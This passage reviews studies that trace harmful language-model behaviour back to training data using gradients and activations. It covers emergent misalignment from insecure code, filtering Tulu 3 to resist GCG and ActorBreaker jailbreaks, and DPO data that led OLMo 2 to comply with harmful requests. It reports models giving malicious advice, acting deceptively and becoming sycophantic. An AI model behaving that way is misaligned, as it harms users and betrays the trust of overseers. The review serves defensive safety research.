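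Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared their scores with those from Feldman and Zhang's method of retraining on random subsets. For fine-tuned language models, their self-influence scores agreed with retraining better than TracIn's did, and took far less computation. Their scores for the influence of one example on another were similar in accuracy to those of existing methods, or more accurate.

The result depends on when the checkpoints were saved. In the two-example calculation, the first example's loss falls from 50 to 0 whether or not the second example agrees with it, but it falls more slowly when they disagree. The first and last checkpoints alone would give both cases the same self-influence, so detecting the slower fall requires checkpoints in between. Tracing a particular answer also requires several checkpoints. With only two, the score is the training example's change in loss multiplied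 by the answer's change in loss, divided by a constant, so every traced answer would rank the training data in the same order or its reverse.

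## Studies that use base-model gradients to find harmful data

A developer can compute base-model gradients before training starts, so a low final loss can't shrink them. They help with safety only if they identify the training examples that later cause harm. In *Follow the Gradient*, they barely identified such examples for insecure code, but a filter built on similar gradients made several models harder to attack.

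### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning models on the narrow task of writing insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code described in the prompts as teaching material.

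*Follow the Gradient* uses the data from that work: 6,000 insecure programming answers and 6,000 secure ones that closely match them. Other researchers had already fine-tuned the two models it studies on the insecure set. One is a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters and the other a Mistral model with 24 billion. The test has four steps:

1. Ask each fine-tuned model open-ended questions unrelated to code, and keep only the answers that a reviewing model judges clearly misaligned.
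2. Compute a compressed gradient for each of these answers and for each of the 12,000 programming examples.
3. Score each programming example by its average similarity to the harmful answers.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the insecure examples from the secure ones, as an AUC.

The score uses only the last four blocks of the network. For each layer, the method multiplies the gradient by fixed random matrices to shrink it to a 32-by-32 matrix, then keeps only the two vectors of 32 numbers whose product best approximates that matrix.

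The researchers then repeated the scoring with gradients taken from each model before it trained on the insecure code. They also scored the examples against the other model's harmful answers.

| Model supplying the gradients | Model that wrote the harmful answers | AUC, fine-tuned model | AUC, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
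| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

All four base-model results are close to 0.5. Fine-tuning made a large difference for Mistral, whichever model wrote the harmful answers, and a small one for Qwen on its own answers. The AUC of 0.247 means secure examples outscored insecure ones in about three quarters of pairs, so a developer who used fine-tuned Qwen to trace Mistral's answers would have blamed the harmless data.

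Larger base models did not reliably do better. Among Qwen coding models that had not trained on the insecure code, AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. With 6,000 examples in each set, random variation between examples would typically shift an AUC by only about 0.005, so these small differences are probably real for the harmful answers used, though a different set of harmful answers could change them.

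A score that is poor at separating individual examples may still be useful for comparing whole datasets. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.552 means that the average insecure example scores about a fifth of a standard deviation above the average secure one. That difference is too small to help much in picking out individual bad examples, but averaging over thousands of examples cancels most of the variation between them, so the two averages could show which dataset is riskier. Here the averages from base Qwen would have identified the right dataset, but those from base Mistral would have identified the wrong one.

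### Trained and untrained examples

*Follow the Gradient* concludes that the link between insecure code and harmful answers appears in the gradients only once the model has become misaligned. But the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and on none of the secure ones. Besides making the models misaligned, fine-tuning changed the gradients of the examples they trained on, and that change alone could separate the insecure examples from the secure ones.

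For example, suppose every programming example, secure or insecure, has a dot product of $-1$ with the harmful answers before training, and training shrinks the insecure examples' gradients to a tenth of their length. The insecure examples now score $-0.1$ and the secure ones $-1$, so the AUC is 1, even though the gradients' directions contain no information about harm. If the dot products had started at $+1$, the AUC would be 0. The basic score in the paper is a dot product, so an effect like this could have contributed to both the 0.865 and the 0.247. Cosine similarity would remove the effect of length, but training on an example can also change the direction of its gradient.

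The size of this effect depends on how closely the models had fitted the insecure code. The paper doesn't report the number of passes through the data or the final loss on these examples, so it is unclear whether the models had overfitted them. Mistral may not have memorised any of the insecure code, so the high AUC for fine-tuned Mistral is weak evidence that final gradients still work for memorised examples.

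Leaving some insecure examples out of fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations. If the omitted examples scored as high as the insecure ones used in training, the score would reflect the code itself. If they scored like the secure examples, the score would mostly reflect which examples the model had trained on.

The test also doesn't measure how removing examples would change the models. It treats all 6,000 insecure examples as equally harmful, and the researchers did not retrain the models without the highest-scoring ones.

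### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing openly harmful. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2024 for two popular instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. In the same year, He, Xia and Henderson looked for the examples responsible. As *Follow the Gradient* describes their method, they scored each example $z$ by

$$g(z)^\top g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)^\top g_{\text{safe}},$$

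where $g(z)$ is the example's gradient, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient for harmful requests with compliant answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for the same requests with refusals. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer.

Fine-tuning on the 100 harmless-looking examples with the highest scores raised the success rate of attacks to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. This was early evidence that gradients can identify data that weakens safety even when the text looks harmless. But a method that finds 100 very damaging examples may still miss most of the damaging data in a large collection.

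### Filtering Tulu 3

The second experiment in *Follow the Gradient* filters Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 instruction examples. The researchers first grouped 43,469 unsafe answers from another public dataset, SafeRLHF, into clusters, then compared the gradient of each Tulu 3 example with the gradients of those answers. They removed the 20 per cent of Tulu 3 with the highest similarity and called the remainder SafeTulu.

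The researchers computed all the gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had not fine-tuned on Tulu 3. It was a stand-in that needed less compute than the four larger models they then trained, three of which came from other families. Computing gradients for the whole collection took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

They compared SafeTulu with the full dataset and with three versions that had 20 per cent removed in other ways: at random, by a language model's safety ratings, and by He and colleagues' score. They then attacked the trained models with GCG, which searches for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model more likely to comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

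| Model trained | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | Judge | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. Qwen's rate fell from 47.7 per cent by 10.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 22 per cent. The largest model had a greater relative reduction, 40 per cent, but its rate was already low and fell by only 4.7 points.

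A second attack, ActorBreaker, leads a model towards a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. SafeTulu lowered the attack's success rate by 3 to 7 points. Scores on general, coding, mathematics and medical tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

The benefit depended on how much data the researchers removed. They varied this amount for the smaller Llama model and again measured the success of GCG attacks:

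| Share of Tulu 3 removed | By gradient similarity | By the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

Removing a second fifth of the data cancelled the benefit of removing the first. The paper suggests that once a filter has removed the harmful data, it starts removing data that supports safety. A developer using this filter would therefore need to retrain with several different amounts of data removed, which would use up some of the compute that the score saves.

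When the filter removed 20 per cent of the data, some of what it removed may already have supported safety. It removed about 40 per cent of each of two subsets that contain harmful requests, and one of the removed examples printed in the paper is a refusal. Gradient scores in the DATE-LM benchmark similarly failed to distinguish refusals from unsafe answers. The filter also removed simple programming tasks and records of failed Python runs more often than other data in their subsets. The paper suggests that direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance, but it calls these patterns suggestive and did not test them separately.

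### Why the two experiments differ

Gradients from models not trained on the data worked in the second experiment but were close to useless in the first. *Follow the Gradient* attributes the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. The link between insecure code and harmful advice on unrelated subjects is very indirect, and may depend on the particular model and how far it has trained. The tendency of instruction data to weaken refusals may be more general, so that a small model's gradients can detect it for other models too.

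The size of the effect supports this explanation. If the scores again follow bell curves with equal spread, a score with an AUC of 0.552 puts only about a quarter of a small group of harmful examples in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with a fifth by chance. Removing so few more harmful examples than chance would probably not have improved the models' safety as much as SafeTulu did.

But the experiments also measure different things. The first tests whether a score can label individual examples, and the second tests whether removing nearly 190,000 examples changes a model. And the researchers did not filter Tulu 3 with gradients from a model already trained on it. SafeTulu therefore shows that base-model gradients can be good enough for filtering, but not whether gradients from later in training would do better.

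### Retraining on half-misaligned datasets

*Concept Influence* avoids the problem of comparing trained with untrained data by training its models on both misaligned and benign examples, which each make up half of its four main datasets. The misaligned halves contain insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions and faulty mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) for one pass, ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained. A language model then rated how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were, from 0 to 100.

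They compared two methods that use gradients from the fine-tuned model with two that use activations from the base model. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. All but the first gradient method use a trait vector, a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil".

- The ordinary influence function, with EK-FAC, traces the answers that best show the trait.
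- Concept Influence, the method that gives the paper its title, replaces the loss on those answers with $v^\top a$, where $v$ is the trait vector and $a$ the model's activations.
- Projection difference measures how much further the training answer lies along $v$ than the answer the base model would have given.
- The vector filter measures only how far the training answer lies along $v$.

Concept Influence removes one of the small factors discussed earlier. The gradient of $v^\top a$ doesn't shrink just because the model is confident in its harmful answer. Concept Influence doesn't change the training example's gradient, however, so a memorised example can still get a score near zero.

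Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered Qwen's "evil" rating on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did best. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the full mixture gave a rating of about 1, and the selected examples gave a rating about ten times as high. The ranking must therefore have found examples that matter more than average.

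The base-model methods did well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with bad medical advice and extreme opinions. They were less reliable for faulty mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference beat the influence function on all four datasets. The vector filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while the influence function took 1,161 seconds, not counting the inverse Hessian.

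The two gradient methods often gave the same example different scores, with a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Yet removing the examples chosen by either method lowered the ratings. Improvement after retraining therefore shows that a selected group contains harmful data, but it is weak evidence that each example's score is accurate.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a Qwen 2 model with 7 billion parameters on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 per cent of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" rating of 0.8.

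These results do not show whether base or fine-tuned models are better sources of gradients, because the base-model methods use activations instead. The comparison therefore changes both the checkpoint and the type of score. The paper leaves a systematic comparison of the two checkpoints to future work. Training also made only one pass through the data, so low loss may have affected these rankings less than it would after many passes.

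### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced an unintended behaviour in OLMo 2, a public language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers first fine-tuned it on example answers and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added an innocent instruction such as a word limit. Without that instruction, it still usually refused.

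Their method uses activations from the model as it was before DPO. For a prompt $p$, let $r_0$ be the earlier model's refusal and $r_1$ the later model's harmful answer. The change in behaviour is

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = a(p,r_1) - a(p,r_0),$$

where $a$ is the average activation over the answer's tokens in one layer. They averaged this vector over 150 prompts to get what they call a probe. For each training pair, they then computed the same difference between the accepted and rejected answers, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe. Subtracting one answer from another to the same prompt removes some of what the two have in common, such as their subject.

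The comparison included LESS, with gradients from a short warm-up run, and a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The researchers removed the highest-ranked of the 378,341 pairs and repeated DPO from the same starting model. With all the data, 7.6 per cent of answers to the test prompts were harmful. Removing pairs gave these rates:

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
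|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| LESS | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Language-model judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The gradients did better than the probe for the smallest removal, about as well for the middle one and worse for the largest. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for training pairs that differ more from the traced behaviour. Some of the variation may also come from retraining. Their confidence intervals cover differences between test prompts but not between training runs, and the results of the three random removals differ by 1.5 percentage points.

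In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused, so the researchers also tried swapping the accepted and rejected answers. Swapping 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe cut the harmful rate to 1.7 per cent, 78 per cent below the original rate. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0 per cent, so the rate with the probe's pairs was about two thirds lower than with random ones.

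The DPO data came from 20 language models, some of which wrote a disproportionate share of the accepted answers in the highest-ranked pairs. Removing all pairs that involved the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to 2.3 per cent when those models were identified with the probe, and to 1.2 per cent when they were identified with a variant of it. When many examples teach the same behaviour, finding their common source can work better than ranking them one at a time.

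Xiao and Aranguri also built an alternative version of the probe, taking the activations for the harmful answer from the model after DPO instead of the earlier checkpoint. They tested each version by adding its vector to the earlier model's activations while that model wrote answers. The model complied with 29 per cent of harmful requests that included an innocent instruction when they used the original version, and 19 per cent when they used the alternative. This suggests that the earlier checkpoint is better for building the probe, but they did not retrain the model on data filtered with the alternative version.

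The researchers first noticed the harmful pairs by clustering a random sample of prompts and training pairs, without looking for a particular behaviour. The clusters mixed ordinary harmful requests with requests that included an innocent instruction. A web version of the study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, does not claim that clustering alone would have found the exact behaviour.

### Answer format and gradient direction

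Base-model gradients may also match examples because their answers share a format, not because they share a task. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reflect the task in a text or only the format of its answer. They rewrote five question sets, on subjects such as science, general knowledge and school mathematics, in seven answer formats each. The formats fell into three classes: yes-or-no judgements, four-option multiple choice, and JSON, a structured data format.

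For each pair of the resulting 35 datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between examples. Some datasets have noisier gradients than others, which lowers this average, so they corrected for it. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average similarities within datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_{AB}$ is the average between them, the corrected value is

$$\frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_A c_B}}.$$

For example, if two datasets each have an internal similarity of 0.25 and an average similarity of 0.1 to each other, the corrected value is 0.4.

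Datasets in the same class of format had a corrected similarity of about 0.4 even when their tasks differed, while the same questions in different classes of format had a similarity of about 0. Format affected similarity more than task did at checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of post-training, and in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Using an earlier checkpoint therefore doesn't solve this problem, and neither does cosine similarity, which the study already used.

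Kim and colleagues found the same preference in data that LESS had selected for earlier experiments. When the target was a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the full pool, which contained no data from the test itself.

Format cannot easily explain the results on insecure code, because the secure and insecure answers closely match in form. But format could explain why the signal is weak. If most of a gradient reflects that the answer is code, the part that reflects a security flaw may be too small to stand out in a base model.

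Format is a more serious concern for SafeTulu, because Tulu 3 mixes code, mathematics, conversation and other kinds of text. The filter may have removed examples partly because their answers had the same form as the unsafe ones. Removing examples for their format could still make a model safer, if short, direct answers teach compliance. Random removal can't show how much format contributed, because it leaves the mix of formats unchanged. A better control would remove random examples with the same mix of formats as those the filter chose. Kim and colleagues recommend testing gradient methods against controls of this kind. They used ordinary question-answering data and didn't retrain any models, so their results don't show how much format matters when filtering for safety.

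### Prediction before training and explanation afterwards

Using a base model's gradients isn't enough to make a method predictive, because the developer also needs harmful answers to compare the training data with. In the insecure-code test, these answers came from a model that had already become misaligned, so even the scores from base-model gradients couldn't be computed before fine-tuning. Xiao and Aranguri's probe likewise uses activations from before DPO but harmful answers from after it, so both methods explain behaviour that someone has already seen.

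SafeTulu needs only existing unsafe answers, and the vector filter needs only a trait vector, so a developer can use either before training. However, the new model may misbehave in ways that these answers or traits do not cover. Prediction and explanation also have different measures of success. A filter succeeds if models trained on the filtered data are safer, and working for several models is an advantage. An explanation has to identify what caused one model's behaviour, and examples that are risky for models in general may not have caused it.

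The table shows which checkpoint each study used and what evidence it provides. None of the studies filtered harmful data with the same gradient score at two different checkpoints and then retrained models on the filtered data.

| Study | Checkpoint used | Task | What the researchers retrained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Follow the Gradient*, insecure code | Fine-tuned and base models | Explanation: separate insecure from secure code | Nothing | AUC of 0.865 fine-tuned and 0.431 base for Mistral; 0.604 and 0.552 for Qwen |
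| *Follow the Gradient*, SafeTulu | Small Qwen model not trained on Tulu 3 | Prediction: filter instruction data | Four models, without 20% of Tulu 3 | Success of GCG attacks fell by 4.7 to 10.7 points |
| *Concept Influence*, gradient methods | Fine-tuned model | Explanation: find the data behind a trait | Qwen and Llama models, without selected examples | Ratings for "evil" in Qwen fell on all four datasets |
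| *Concept Influence*, activation methods | Base model | Prediction: find data likely to teach a trait | The same models, and Qwen 2 on parts of OASST1 | Worked well on data resembling the trait, less reliably on faulty mathematics |
| Xiao and Aranguri, probe | Model before DPO | Explanation: trace compliance with harmful requests | OLMo 2, without 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 2.9% |
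| Xiao and Aranguri, LESS | Warm-up checkpoints | The same | The same | Harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 5.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Many, from early pretraining to the end of post-training | Separate the effects of format and task | Nothing | Similarity of about 0.4 for shared format and about 0 for shared task |
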